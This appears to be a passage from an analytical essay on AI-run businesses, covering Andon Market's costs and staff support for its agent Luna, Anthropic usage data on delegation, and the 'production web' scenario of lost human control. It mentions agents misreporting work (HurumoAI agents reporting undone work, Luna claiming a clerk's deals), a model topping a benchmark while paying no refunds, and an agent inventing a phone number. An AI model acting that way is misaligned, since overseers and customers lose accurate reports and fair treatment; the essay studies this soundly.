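All three scales mainly describe how people have designed a system or what they allow it to do. To judge an AI-run business, we also need to know what people actually did, how long it took them and who paid.

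### Where did Andon Market's money go?

TIME reported in mid-August 2026 that Andon Market's bank balance had fallen from $100,000 in March to $61,186, according to Mint's *In a first, AI boss sacks employee at San Francisco retail store*. In September, etailment put the shop's revenue so far at about $20,000 and Andon Labs' bill from Anthropic for Luna's model at about the same amount.

If all the revenue went into the shop's account, the most that can have left it is

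$100,000 + $20,000 − $61,186 = $58,814

If the revenue went elsewhere, only $38,814 left the account. The revenue figure is also a few weeks newer than the balance, so the true maximum for mid-August is probably a little lower.

Rent of $7,500 a month comes to $37,500 over five months. Wages take some guesswork. Bloomberg reported that Luna offered one clerk $21 an hour and that he negotiated $24. SUCCESS reports that Luna paid its female employees $2 an hour less than the man it hired, which suggests a rate of about $22. The shop's website listed 56 opening hours a week, and about 19 weeks passed between the opening on April 1 and TIME's report. With one person in the shop at a time, all on the lower rate, wages would be

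56 × 19 × $22 = $23,408

This is a low estimate because it leaves out payroll taxes and any hours when two clerks worked together. Bloomberg's reporter saw two attendants in the shop, and two full-time workers at an average of $23 an hour would have cost about $35,000. Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026) reports that Luna had hired three people before the dismissal and that at least one of them worked part-time, so the actual cost could lie between the low estimate and $35,000.

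| Cost | Low estimate |
|---|---|
| Rent | $37,500 |
| Wages | $23,400 |
| Model | $20,000 |
| Total | $80,900 |
| Most that can have left the account | $58,800 |

At least $22,100 of these costs must have come from outside the budget. That figure excludes what the shop spent on candles, painters, and the contractor who built its furniture.

Rent and wages together exceed the maximum by about $2,100. Rent and the model bill would fit but leave only $1,300 for stock and furniture, while wages and the model bill would leave a more believable $15,400. So if the rent came out of the budget, Andon Labs almost certainly paid most of the other two costs separately.

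Andon Labs probably paid the rent separately. Bloomberg describes the lease as Andon Labs' own commitment and the $100,000 as money the company then gave Luna to run the store. Legally, the company also pays the wages. But none of these reports says which costs Andon Labs later charged to Luna's budget.

The bank balance alone implies a subsidy of about $1.94 per dollar of revenue. Adding up the three estimated costs instead gives at least $3.05. If Andon Labs paid all three separately and the $58,800 was spent on stock, furniture and other expenses, the subsidy was nearly $6, though part of that money would be in unsold stock. These figures exclude the time of Andon Labs' own staff.

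The shop's entire revenue was only a little over half its rent, so the profit margin on its goods didn't cover the rent and operating costs, although Luna told Sherwood News that it did. In April Luna had calculated that the store needed about $500 a day to break even, but revenue since then has averaged roughly $130 a day.

Model fees alone would be a serious problem. The SFGATE reporter quoted by Slashdot wrote that revenue lagged far behind the cost of the model, a wider gap than etailment's figures suggest. Tuutti (2026) reported in November, in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, that the café gets fewer than ten purchases on most days and that on many days Mona's model costs at least as much as the café takes in. In the simulated year of Vending-Bench 2, by contrast, model fees were about 5% of GPT-6 Astra's profit. An AI managing a real business runs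 up fees even when nobody is buying anything, because it still has to answer messages and check on its staff.

### What the staff did for Luna

Fortune reports that Petersson says his company's businesses have zero human "decision-makers". At Andon Market, however, an employee, Leah Stamm, served as Luna's main human contact, according to News Anyway. An automatic system checks Luna's behavior against its instructions and alerts Andon Labs when Luna breaks a rule. Staff can then step in through Slack.

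Luna needed regular direction from an Andon Labs employee, according to store logs described by TIME and cited in The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US*. Andon Labs also had to intervene several times because Luna didn't reliably follow labor law unless the employees saw to it themselves, etailment reports, citing Spiegel. Andon Labs staff also reviewed the dismissal and told the employee about it, since Luna had recommended a conversation but couldn't hold one in person.

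It is less clear how many ordinary decisions need approval. The SFGATE reporter wrote that people had to rubber-stamp any decision Luna made. Luna gave a different account when it answered readers of the website Hacker News who had asked for logs separating its decisions from human ones. In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, written 13 days after the opening, it said that it makes dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, and turns to "the Board" when a tool breaks or it is unsure about strategy. It gave greeting cards and tinned seafood as examples of orders nobody had approved first.

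The alert system makes Luna's version more plausible for small purchases, since a person who checked everything in advance would have less need for alerts. But the post contains no log or totals, and an agent's description of its own work is weak evidence. The agents at HurumoAI, for example, reported work that nobody had done.

In the post, Luna also claims credit for securing consignment deals, in which the shop sells goods for their makers, and for building relationships with local artists. A clerk told Bloomberg that he was working on such deals and that he had helped start the program to display local artists' paintings, with Luna's approval. Both probably contributed. Someone reading a log that recorded only the final order would attribute the clerk's idea to Luna.

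The shop's design can also make the agent's share of the work look larger. The clerk wasn't allowed to sell the SFGATE reporter a soda, so the reporter had to order it by telephone from Luna, which at first misheard the order as "lollipop". This would count as a sale handled by the AI, even though the clerk could have handled it faster.

Andon Labs doesn't appear to have published how many hours its staff spend on the shop, how often they intervene, or what share of decisions they approve or reverse. It also doesn't seem to have released accounts showing who paid the rent, the wages and the model bill. Screens in the shop display its sales to the dollar, but sales alone don't show what the shop costs to run.

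Andon Labs should be able to provide much of this. Its founders told Observer that they monitor every interaction and analyze the records. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) gave totals for its vending machines, including more than $14,000 in sales from seven machines, with a warning that these were not profits. A similar report on the shop could add the staff's hours and interventions.

### When people were the product

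Andon Labs has been open about employing people and prompting Luna. In other cases, people dispute whether a company hid the human work from those who paid for automation.

Nate was a shopping app that promised to complete a purchase at any online store with one tap. In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with securities fraud and wire fraud. The indictment alleges that he raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed the purchases, when the automation rate was effectively zero and contractors in the Philippines filled in the orders by hand.

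Customers had little chance of noticing the human work, because a parcel looks the same whether a person or software entered the address. Investors had more reason to care. If a worker earns $6 an hour and spends five minutes on each order, labor costs 50 cents per order, or $500,000 for a million orders and $5 million for ten million. Real automation might have a high fixed cost but add only a few cents per order. A company that relies on human labor can therefore look promising with a thousand customers and lose more money with every customer it adds. To detect this, an investor would need to know the hours of labor per order as well as the number of orders.

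Builder.ai, a London company that sold custom apps, is a less clear case. It advertised an AI assistant called Natasha, raised hundreds of millions of dollars from investors including Microsoft, and began insolvency proceedings in 2025. Press reports put its 2024 revenue at about a quarter of what it had previously claimed. It also employed many human developers, which was publicly known. In 2019, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company, then called Engineer.ai, had exaggerated how much of the work its AI did.

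After the collapse, a story spread online that 700 engineers in India had pretended to be the AI. Former employees disputed this in the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer. They said the company had real software for tasks such as planning projects, while human developers wrote the customers' apps. Their account is more plausible, since people could hardly have typed answers fast enough to pass for a chatbot.

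Overstated sales hide how much a business depends on its investors' money, whereas engineers posing as software would hide a different human input, their labor. Evidence of overstated sales doesn't establish that engineers posed as software, and a company can exaggerate its automation without faking all of it.

The incentives also differ between businesses. A company selling automation has an incentive to hide its workers, just as the people behind crypto agents such as Truth Terminal gained from playing down their control. An employer accused of letting software fire people may prefer to stress its staff's involvement. Andon Labs has reasons to do both, because it sells a platform for autonomous businesses and is legally responsible for its employees.

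### What a trial should disclose

A trial of an AI-run business should publish at least five things:

1. **Instructions.** The agent's starting prompt and every later change to its prompt or tools, with dates and the hours people spent on them.
2. **Approvals.** The number and dollar value of decisions that needed a person's consent, next to the totals for all decisions, and how many the person refused or changed.
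3. **Labor.** Weekly hours for hired workers and for the owner's staff, listed separately, including time spent monitoring the agent.
4. **Interventions.** A dated list of corrections, hints and rescues, with a sentence on what the agent had been about to do.
5. **Money.** Revenue, stock, rent, wages and model fees, with the name of whoever paid each bill, and any money the owner added later.

Most of this information could come from bank statements, time sheets and the agent's message history. Neither the agent nor an owner who is selling the agent should compile it alone. An outside auditor could check a random week, for example by comparing every message from staff with the published list of interventions. The public version can omit workers' names and private conversations.

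Even complete records won't show which help the business needed, since staff may answer a question that the agent could have settled. An owner could test this by withdrawing help for two weeks. People would still handle safety, pay and legal duties, but nobody would remind the agent of its own rules, suggest an answer or top up its account. If sales held steady and the shop opened on time, much of the usual help was probably unnecessary. At Andon Market, such a trial could start by charging the rent, wages and model bill to Luna's $61,186. At the estimated rates, that money would last about five months, even if sales continued as before and Luna bought no new stock.

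## Usage data on delegation to AI in business

The most detailed figures on how quickly ordinary businesses are handing work over to AI come from the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports that Anthropic has published since early 2025 on how people use its Claude models. Surveys of firms cover far more of the economy but use much simpler questions. A single experimental shop like Andon Market can't show the pace across ordinary businesses.

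### Five ways of working with Claude

The index sorts conversations into automation, in which the user hands Claude a task, and augmentation, in which the user and Claude work on it together. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, list five patterns within these groups. A café owner might use all of them in a week:

| Group | Pattern | What the user does | Example |
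|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | Directive | Hands over a task with little further discussion | "Translate this menu into English." |
| Automation | Feedback loop | Hands over a task and reacts to the result | Has Claude edit an email, then asks for a more casual version |
| Augmentation | Task iteration | Develops the work together with Claude | Plans the staff rota with Claude, changing it as they go |
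| Augmentation | Learning | Asks for information or an explanation | Asks how sales tax applies to takeaway food |
| Augmentation | Validation | Asks for comments on their own work | Shows Claude a finished budget and asks for mistakes |

For each edition from September 2025 to March 2026, Anthropic took about a million conversations from a single week and used a Claude model to classify each one by pattern. A few percent fitted no pattern.

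Some of the categories are hard to tell apart. An owner who asks for a more casual email is automating, but if she suggests a few phrases of her own, the model might reasonably label the conversation task iteration instead. The results also depend on which model does the labeling. When Anthropic had two models label the August 2025 conversations, the automation share was 49% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 45% with the older Sonnet 3.7.

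### A rise and a partial reversal

On Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, the share of directive conversations rose from 27% to 39% in the first eight months of 2025, and automation overtook augmentation. Appel and colleagues suggested that the models had improved or that users had learned to trust them with whole tasks. Anthropic (2026) reported in January that much of the rise had disappeared within three months.

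| Data from | Directive (chat) | Automation (chat) | Augmentation (chat) | Automation (API) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 27% | 41% | 56% | – |
| August 2025 | 39% | 49% | 47% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 32% | 45% | 52% | about 75% |
| February 2026 | – | – | slightly higher | sharply lower |

The last column covers Anthropic's API, which companies' own software uses to send requests to Claude. The 77% figure can overstate how much work businesses delegate. If a company's software asks Claude to label each incoming email, every request counts as automation, even if a person reads and answers all the emails. Anthropic analyses each API request separately, so it can't identify a discussion that runs over several requests.

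Anthropic (2026) reported in March that automation had "decreased sharply" in the API data while augmentation had risen only slightly, so many more requests must have fitted neither group. The most likely reason is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which by then produced a large share of the sampled requests. It splits a job into many small requests, and Anthropic labels each one as a separate task. A user who tells Claude Code to repair a booking page has delegated the whole job, but a single request from the middle of that job may not look like delegation.

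For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) changed how it samples conversations and published no overall split between automation and augmentation, so the edition doesn't continue the series. In mid-November, Anthropic's dashboard for the index still listed June 26 as its last update.

### Did people really start delegating less?

The automation share on Claude.ai fell four points between August and November 2025, the same amount by which changing the labelling model had shifted the August figure. Anthropic changed the model again for November, to Sonnet 4.5. It described the effects of such changes as modest, but the fall was modest too. The November share was also four points above January's 41%, which Anthropic took as a sign that the underlying trend was still upward. That could be right, but four points is too little to establish a trend when changing the labelling model can shift the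 share by as much.

Directive use fell by seven points. The fall appeared across many kinds of work, so a different mix of tasks probably doesn't explain it. Anthropic thought new features, such as file creation and memory of earlier conversations, might have encouraged people to work with Claude for longer.

By February, new sign-ups had brought in more people with casual questions about things like sports results. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. Coding was also moving from the chat service to the API.

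When work moves from chat to Claude Code, the automation share of the remaining chats can rise or fall. If 49 of 100 conversations are automated and eight of those 49 move, the share falls to 45%. If eight collaborative ones move instead, it rises to 53%. People may be delegating more in both cases. Anthropic describes the coding work that moved as largely collaborative, so the move should have raised the automation share and can't easily explain why it fell.

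The clearest sign of greater delegation is the difference between products. Anthropic's June edition rates how much Claude decides for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher than Anthropic's chat and office products, and about two thirds of that gap came from people delegating more on the same kinds of task. For example, the median chat that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of discussion, while the median Claude Code session took one human prompt. Most of the gap remained when Anthropic compared sessions running on the same model family. If people keep moving to agents, delegation will probably grow even if the chat figures stay flat.

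Experience with Claude doesn't seem to have the same effect. Anthropic had guessed in 2025 that experienced users would automate more, but found in February 2026 that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were much less likely to use Claude directively. They also iterated more and succeeded more often. The difference may reflect who kept using Claude, since people who were disappointed had time to leave. Still, the finding doesn't fit a simple version of Critch's story in which people check less as they get used to the software.

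### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. According to Appel and colleagues, the share that had used it "in producing goods or services" rose from 3.7% in fall 2023 to 9.7% in early August 2025. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports more recent Census figures, which rose from about 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026.

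The apparent near doubling of adoption between August and November 2025 seems to come from a broader survey question. McCrory (2026), in *Where Is the AI Jobs Apocalypse?*, describes the one in five American companies as using AI "in at least one part of their business". A bakery that has a chatbot write its advertisements would fit that description but might not have counted under the older question. The increase of four points in eight months is the better guide to how quickly use is spreading. Survey answers still show very little about how much control AI has, because the bakery and Andon Market would both say yes.

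*The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, so it benefits if executives think their competitors are ahead. "Scaling" could also mean anything from using an agent to reset passwords in every office to using one to buy raw materials.

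In the same survey, the share reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%. If firms that automated were already driving out the others, that share would probably have risen. A flat share doesn't rule out competitive pressure, though, because a firm may automate just to keep up with its competitors and earn no more than before.

### The company that has automated most

In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's own AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. This is the steepest rise among these figures and the hardest for outsiders to check. Anthropic defined "leads", used its own models for the ratings, and counted work that people still supervise. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) points out that the company has an interest in portraying its technology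 as revolutionary, to attract users and investors.

Anthropic's engineers had given a more cautious picture a year earlier. In an August 2025 survey of 132 engineers, respondents said they could fully delegate at most about a fifth of their tasks, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*. The two figures measure different things, since an engineer may still check every result of a project that Claude leads.

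*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026, agents working interactively with employees logged six hours for every hour the employees worked. But Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. If the six hours include the waiting, only about 1.2 of them are active work (6 × 0.2).

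The boards in Critch's story give up their meetings because of delays like these. Wilmers and colleagues call human attention the bottleneck and estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

So far, Anthropic's employees seem to have responded partly by supervising more efficiently. They build tools for following what the agents do, and the share of interactive sessions spent on setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. This is some evidence against the assumption that people under pressure simply give up control. The data don't show how much output now goes unread, which would matter more.

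Two of the study's four authors work at Anthropic. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* reports that the study used internal data and 17 interviews, and that its authors cautioned that other employers couldn't copy many of the company's practices. Anthropic is growing very fast and builds the agents itself, so it may be either an early example of what other firms will do or an exception.

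### A delegated task is not a delegated decision

In Anthropic's example, a request to translate a paragraph into French is highly automated because the user hands over the whole task, but it leaves Claude very little to decide. A café could have Claude translate its menu every day without giving up control of the business.

The labels can also overstate automation. If Claude writes a memo and the user rewrites half of it in another program, the conversation still counts as automation. Anthropic acknowledged this in a caveat quoted by HR Dive.

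Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measures decisions more directly, using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session, classified each as planning (what to do and when it is finished) or execution (such as which files to change), and judged whether the user or Claude had made it. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

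People therefore kept most of the control that matters for the production web, though they handed over a substantial share of the planning, 30%. A person who tells Claude to build an ordering system gives up very little control by letting it choose the file names, but gives up more by letting it decide when to reorder, and may not notice if the reordering rule is buried in the code.

In Critch's scenario, software takes over managers' decisions first. In a survey linked to usage data in Anthropic's June edition, managers made up 23% of the roughly 9,700 respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. Anthropic infers that managers mostly use Claude for other things. The share of management tasks on Claude.ai was about 5% in January 2025, 3% in August 2025 and 5% in February 2026, showing little overall trend.

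Some business uses are growing faster. In the API data, the shares of automated sales outreach and automated trading work at least doubled between November 2025 and February 2026. Agents did similar work in earlier experiments, when Bottleneck Labs' agents emailed strangers and the models in Alpha Arena traded crypto. But Anthropic's trading category also includes informing human traders and proposing investments, where a person makes the final decision.

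The Anthropic figures cover only that company's customers. They exclude firms that run an open model on their own computers, and firms that switch from Claude to a competitor drop out of the data. McCrory, who leads Anthropic's economics team, wrote in August 2026 that there was no job for which AI systematically handled all the tasks.

None of these series counts firms run by AI, and it would be very hard to identify one from the index. If Luna ordered candles, answered an employee and changed a price through the API, Anthropic's method would record these as three unrelated office tasks. The data would not show that they came from the same shop or that no person had approved them.

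### Counting the decisions that managers hand over

Suppose a wholesaler's software proposes 200 price changes a month. In the first year, a manager reviews all of them and rejects 30. In the second year, the software makes 180 changes by itself and the manager reviews only the 20 largest. The software sends Claude the same 200 requests in both years, so the automation share doesn't change, and the wholesaler's Census answer is still yes. But the manager has handed over most of the pricing decisions, which is the first step of Critch's story.

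A better measure would follow the same ordinary firms for several years and record who makes decisions such as setting prices, choosing suppliers, hiring people and approving budgets. For each decision, researchers would need the same approval records that a trial of a single AI-run business should publish. Anthropic's method of attributing decisions could help sort these records, but it would have to cover automated systems that run without a user present. The Claude Code study leaves out these systems, and a business run by AI would do most of its work through them.

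The reasons for each change matter as much as the number of changes. A wholesaler might stop reviewing the prices its software sets because the software had made no serious mistakes for a year, or because a rival updated its prices every hour and the review took two days. Only the second reason supports Critch's claim about competitive pressure. Researchers could also compare firms in fast-moving markets with similar firms in slower ones, and check whether the firms that kept reviewing prices lost customers.

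The Census Bureau could cheaply collect a rough version of this data by adding a question to its survey: "In the last two weeks, did software set prices, place orders or select staff without a person approving each decision?" Asking the same firms again would show how many had answered yes one year and no the next. Those firms would be especially informative because, in Critch's story, competition makes it very hard for firms to return decisions to people.

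## Whether present incompetence is evidence against the production web

Managers have good reason not to let AI agents set prices or select staff unsupervised, because agents have so far often done these jobs badly. Even with funding, tools and help from specialists in running AI agents, Andon Market loses money, and the seven agents in Bottleneck Labs' 72-hour trial found no paying customers. An ordinary firm would have less expert help and would have to pay for the mistakes itself. Sceptics therefore argue that ordinary firms will keep people in charge, and that companies run by people can't form a web that needs no people.

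Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University make a broader version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They write that poorly controlled AI "will be too error prone to make business sense", and expect market forces to keep people in control. A system would also have to prove reliable at small tasks before anyone trusted it with large ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible broke traffic laws on the way, its owner would shut it down and redesign it. By the same reasoning, an agent that orders 120 eggs for a café without a stove would not be trusted to run a power station.

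Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's abilities to keep growing and human jobs to shift towards specifying tasks and supervising machines. A profitable AI-run shop therefore wouldn't refute their view if people still controlled it.

They also concede, in Critch's favor, that if a person must approve every action, either the person starts approving without checking or the firm loses out to a less safe competitor. They put more trust in cheaper controls such as periodic audits, automatic stops, and monitoring that alerts a person only when something looks wrong. The disagreement with Critch then depends on whether competition would gradually lead firms to drop these controls too. A spending limit costs a firm very little to keep, whereas a weekly board meeting can delay every important decision.

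### Careful firms and careless ones

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, replies that the most aggressive users, not the most careful, set the pace of adoption. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without their hospitals' involvement. It also cites X's chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update. The company briefly took Grok offline, and people went on asking it factual questions after it returned.

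Doctors' use of chatbots to check treatment plans is weak evidence for the production web, because the doctors still make the decisions. The case of Grok is a better example of a company tolerating serious errors, though the company had not put Grok in charge of a business.

Companies may also be less careful than Narayanan and Kapoor expect. *AlphaEval* (2026) reports that, in a survey of 27 companies that make AI products, 63% had little confidence that model updates improved their products, and about a quarter had no explicit criteria for judging them. A company that can't tell whether its agent works can hardly require it to succeed at minor tasks before giving it important ones. However, the survey is small, and many of these products may make no important decisions.

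### Losses that both sides expected

Losses at AI-run businesses are evidence against the production web only if they are less likely in a world where the web will form than in one where it won't. After a workshop in July 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk, with several of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. Both sides agree that even at the end of 2029, AI might not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. People who disagree sharply about the next decade can therefore still agree in expecting an AI shopkeeper to fail in 2026.

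Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. For a hypothesis H and observed losses L,

P(H | L) = P(H) × P(L | H) ÷ P(L)

P(H) is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence, and P(L | H) is the chance of seeing losses if it is true. P(L) is the overall chance of losses, averaged over all the hypotheses. Every starting probability and every chance of losses in this table is invented:

| Hypothesis | Before the trials | Chance of losses in 2026 | After losses in 2026 | Chance that losses continue to 2032 | After losses to 2032 |
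|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A web forms by 2030 | 2% | 40% | 0.9% | – | 0% |
| A web forms between 2031 and 2050 | 8% | 95% | 8.1% | 30% | 3.2% |
| No web forms by 2050 | 90% | 95% | 91% | 80% | 96.8% |

For a web that forms by 2030, the calculation is 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.008. The products for a later web and for no web are 0.076 and 0.855, so the overall chance of losses is 0.939. The probability of an early web therefore falls from 2% to 0.008 ÷ 0.939, or about 0.9%. But losses were just as likely with a later web as with no web, so the total probability of a web falls only from 10% to 8.9%.

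Losses that continue until 2032 would be much stronger evidence against the production web. By then models should be far better, and if firms were soon to operate without people, they should already be able to run a shop. In the example, the probability of a web falls to 3.2%, partly because the deadline for the early version has passed.

The result for 2026 depends heavily on the 40% figure. Someone who thinks even an early web would probably start with shops that lose money might use 80% instead, and the probability of an early web would then fall only from 2% to 1.7%.

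People who expect the production web can always say it will arrive later. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander defines a "diffusion gap" between the arrival of AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and the time when AI actually does half of them. A long gap is plausible, but without a limit on its length, no number of failed AI-run businesses could count against the scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis is also hard to test. In a guide on their website, AI as Normal Technology, they say its core is a causal account of how AI affects society, not any specific impact, and admit that many readers find this almost tautological. Today's losses can't do much to confirm their thesis, because it would also be compatible with profits.

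### Two lamps in Cairo

Scores in simulated businesses have risen quickly, so the losses of real businesses look more surprising than they did in 2025. Few studies measure the same job both in simulation and in a real business. In *Memphis* (Ahmed and Khalil, 2026), GPT-6.1 Sol managed two human workers in Cairo by chat. It had five shifts and 7,000 Egyptian pounds to produce as many USB desk lamps as possible from bought parts, and it produced two. In AutoVend, the same model had managed 20 simulated vending machines and earned more than the inventory program.

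Cairo's shops caused some of the trouble. In 12 of the 19 cases where a worker first asked a shop for an item, the shop had none, too few or the wrong kind. But Ahmed and Khalil blame the model's decisions more. The model found a shop with five suitable stands but bought only one, and never managed to buy another. A technician next door to the parts shop wired the first lamp, but the model then sent six more sets of parts across the city. About two thirds of the money the workers reported spending went on rides and a courier.

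Ahmed and Khalil then built a simulation of the first two shifts, in which another language model played the workers, the shops and the city. Sol delivered an average of 1.0 lamps without advice and 9.2 with a page of advice on where to buy parts and who could wire them. Claude Opus 5.5 improved from 2.2 to 4.6.

In this case, much of the failure seems to have come from missing local knowledge that fits on one page. A single failed trial is therefore weak evidence that an agent can't do a job. But people wrote the page after seeing what went wrong and revised it with Sol in mind, so it is human input and may exaggerate Sol's improvement. In 11 of 15 trials without the advice, Opus also stopped looking for stands or lights while more were available, a problem that an address list wouldn't necessarily solve. The evidence would be more convincing if an agent used the advice to manage real workers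 in Cairo.

The simulation may still be a little too easy. Sol averaged one lamp in the simulation but had none after two shifts in Cairo, although one real attempt is too few for a firm comparison. An earlier version was much easier. It let an agent tape light strips inside cardboard tubes, an untested design that worked every time, so Ahmed and Khalil made setbacks about as frequent as in Cairo.

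They also give a limit on how far a simulated score can be from the real one. For a given agent,

difference in average score ≤ highest possible score × sum of the simulator's errors at each step

The simulator's error at each step is the largest amount by which its probabilities for what happens next are off. If the maximum score is ten lamps and the error is 1% at each of 50 steps, the scores can differ by up to five lamps. A year of Vending-Bench 2 takes at least 3,000 messages. If each message counts as a step, an average error of one in 3,000 is enough for the limit on the difference to equal the maximum score, and the limit then guarantees nothing. This is the worst case, and real errors may partly cancel out.

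Other comparisons of simulations with reality also find gaps, but not always in the same direction. *RobotAgentBench* (2026) found that robots generally did worse in reality than in matched simulations. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that control smart homes. Its simulator passed all 240 trials with lights, while a camera in a real home recorded 42 failures lasting less than a second. But *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a study by Seshadri and colleagues in which simulated shoppers made agents look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on hard ones. Reducing simulated profits by a fixed percentage would therefore not reliably predict real ones.

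### Why a simulated shop earns more

At least five differences could explain why agents do better in simulated shops, and researchers can test all of them to some extent.

| Explanation | Why simulated and real results differ | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Costs | The simulation charges a small fee and no wages | Charge the simulated agent realistic rent and wages |
| Demand | A formula supplies the customers | Give a human manager the same real shop and budget |
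| Memory | A real shop produces more details than the agent's notes record | Replay decisions with the notes alone and with the full record |
| Novelty | Curious visitors buy things, and pranksters cost money | Open a similar shop without advertising that an AI manages it |
| Local knowledge | The agent doesn't know the suppliers or the neighborhood | Give it a page of advice, as in the lamp simulation |

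Costs are the easiest difference to check. Vending-Bench 2 charges $730 a year to operate the machine, while Andon Market's rent is $90,000 a year. GPT-6 Astra's record gain of about $15,000 would cover two months of that rent. A shop can sell far more than a vending machine, but much of the difference between simulated profits and real losses may be due to costs rather than the agent's skill.

Demand is harder to test because nobody knows what a good human manager would earn at Andon Market's address. Even a simulator based on real sales predicts individual machines poorly. Shi and colleagues' simulator matched total sales almost exactly, but its errors for each machine and week added up to 47% of sales. The errors were 56% for a forecast that assumed each machine would sell as much as in the previous four weeks.

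Novelty can make a real shop look better or worse than it is. A reporter from the newsletter Sources visited Andon Market partly to find out whether it was a stunt, and concluded in *What happens when AI runs a store* that the answer was "somewhere in between". Curious visitors like this may add sales that an ordinary shop wouldn't get. But in Anthropic's office, novelty cost the shop money.

That shop is also the best evidence that improvement in simulated businesses can be followed by improvement in real ones, since Anthropic reported mostly profitable weeks by late 2025. But the office provided the space and steady customers, so the improvement doesn't show that an agent could now run a shop that earns enough to cover its rent.

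### Ability, competition and drift

The production web scenario rests on three claims: that AI agents can run firms, that competition forces firms to use them, and that such firms drift away from human interests. The agents' present incompetence bears mainly on the first.

A success tells us more about agents' abilities than a failure does, because an agent may fail a test for an incidental reason, such as a check designed to keep out bots. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that real-world trials with a little human help can show what agents may soon do widely. In their trial, an agent developed an iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store with one avoidable human intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some login details.

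One published app doesn't show how often an agent would succeed, and a business needs it to succeed reliably. Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a proposal by Kapoor, Narayanan and others to measure reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind accuracy. An agent that gets the payroll right in 11 months out of 12 is 92% accurate, but few employees would accept that.

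Incompetence is weak evidence about drift and may even conceal it. Owners watch a shop closely when its manager forgets the staff handbook. They may check less when the shop does well, as the boards do in Critch's story, so researchers should look for drift in successful businesses.

The tests that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on can also miss misconduct when an agent is successful. Owners will notice an order of useless eggs because they pay for it, but they can more easily overlook dishonesty that makes money. An owner who looked only at the balance would have promoted Claude Opus 4.7, which set a record in Vending-Bench 2 while paying no refunds.

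### Trials without bankruptcies

The claim about competition applies only to markets where unprofitable firms close and profitable ones grow, and neither happens in the subsidised trials. Andon Market stays open because Andon Labs pays for it. In Vending-Bench 2, Astra's profit disappears when the simulation ends, so the agent can't use it to open more shops.

An average loss can be misleading when the profitable businesses can keep growing. Suppose investors start 100 AI-run shops with equal capital, and 95 lose all of it in the first year. The other five double their capital every year. After one year, the group has lost 90% of its money. After five years, the five survivors together have as much capital as 160 shops started with (5 × 2⁵).

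Doubling every year is a very generous assumption, because a neighborhood can support only a limited number of gift shops. The survivors would also need a lasting advantage rather than luck, and they would have to beat firms run by people. But a good agent's instructions are much easier to copy than a good manager. The existing trials don't show how quickly successful businesses could spread, because nobody has let them expand.

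The missing pressure also favors the sceptics in one way, since subsidies make AI-run shops look more durable than they are.

Competition can also reward caution. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that Waymo was both the most careful and the most successful of four rival self-driving car companies. Cruise, which was more aggressive, lost its license and fell behind. But they also describe races to the bottom in mining, meatpacking and steamboats, where companies could leave others to bear the cost of accidents until regulation changed that. Whether competition makes AI-run firms careful will depend largely on who pays for their mistakes. A café pays for the eggs it orders by mistake, but a false invoice costs other people money too.

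### When a bad agent is cheap enough

Firms may also use incompetent agents because they are cheap. Suppose a human manager costs $5,000 a month, and an agent costs $500 but its mistakes cost an extra $3,000. The firm saves $1,500 a month by using the agent. If customers or strangers bear the cost of those mistakes, it saves $4,500.

Agents aren't yet that cheap in a real shop, since Luna's model has cost about as much as Andon Market has taken in. They are cheaper in software, where the app in the trial by Kapoor and colleagues cost about $25 to develop. Nearly all of the trial's $1,000 total went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. At $25 each, 100 apps would cost $2,500, so a single success could pay for all the failures. Kapoor and colleagues warned that app stores should prepare for large numbers of spam submissions. Their agent had made up a phone number for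 Apple's reviewers.

Cheap, bad agents could cause plenty of trouble without creating a production web, though they might still help one form later. If firms let go of the managers who knew how to set prices and choose suppliers, they would find it harder to return those decisions to people once the agents improved.

### Results that would change the odds

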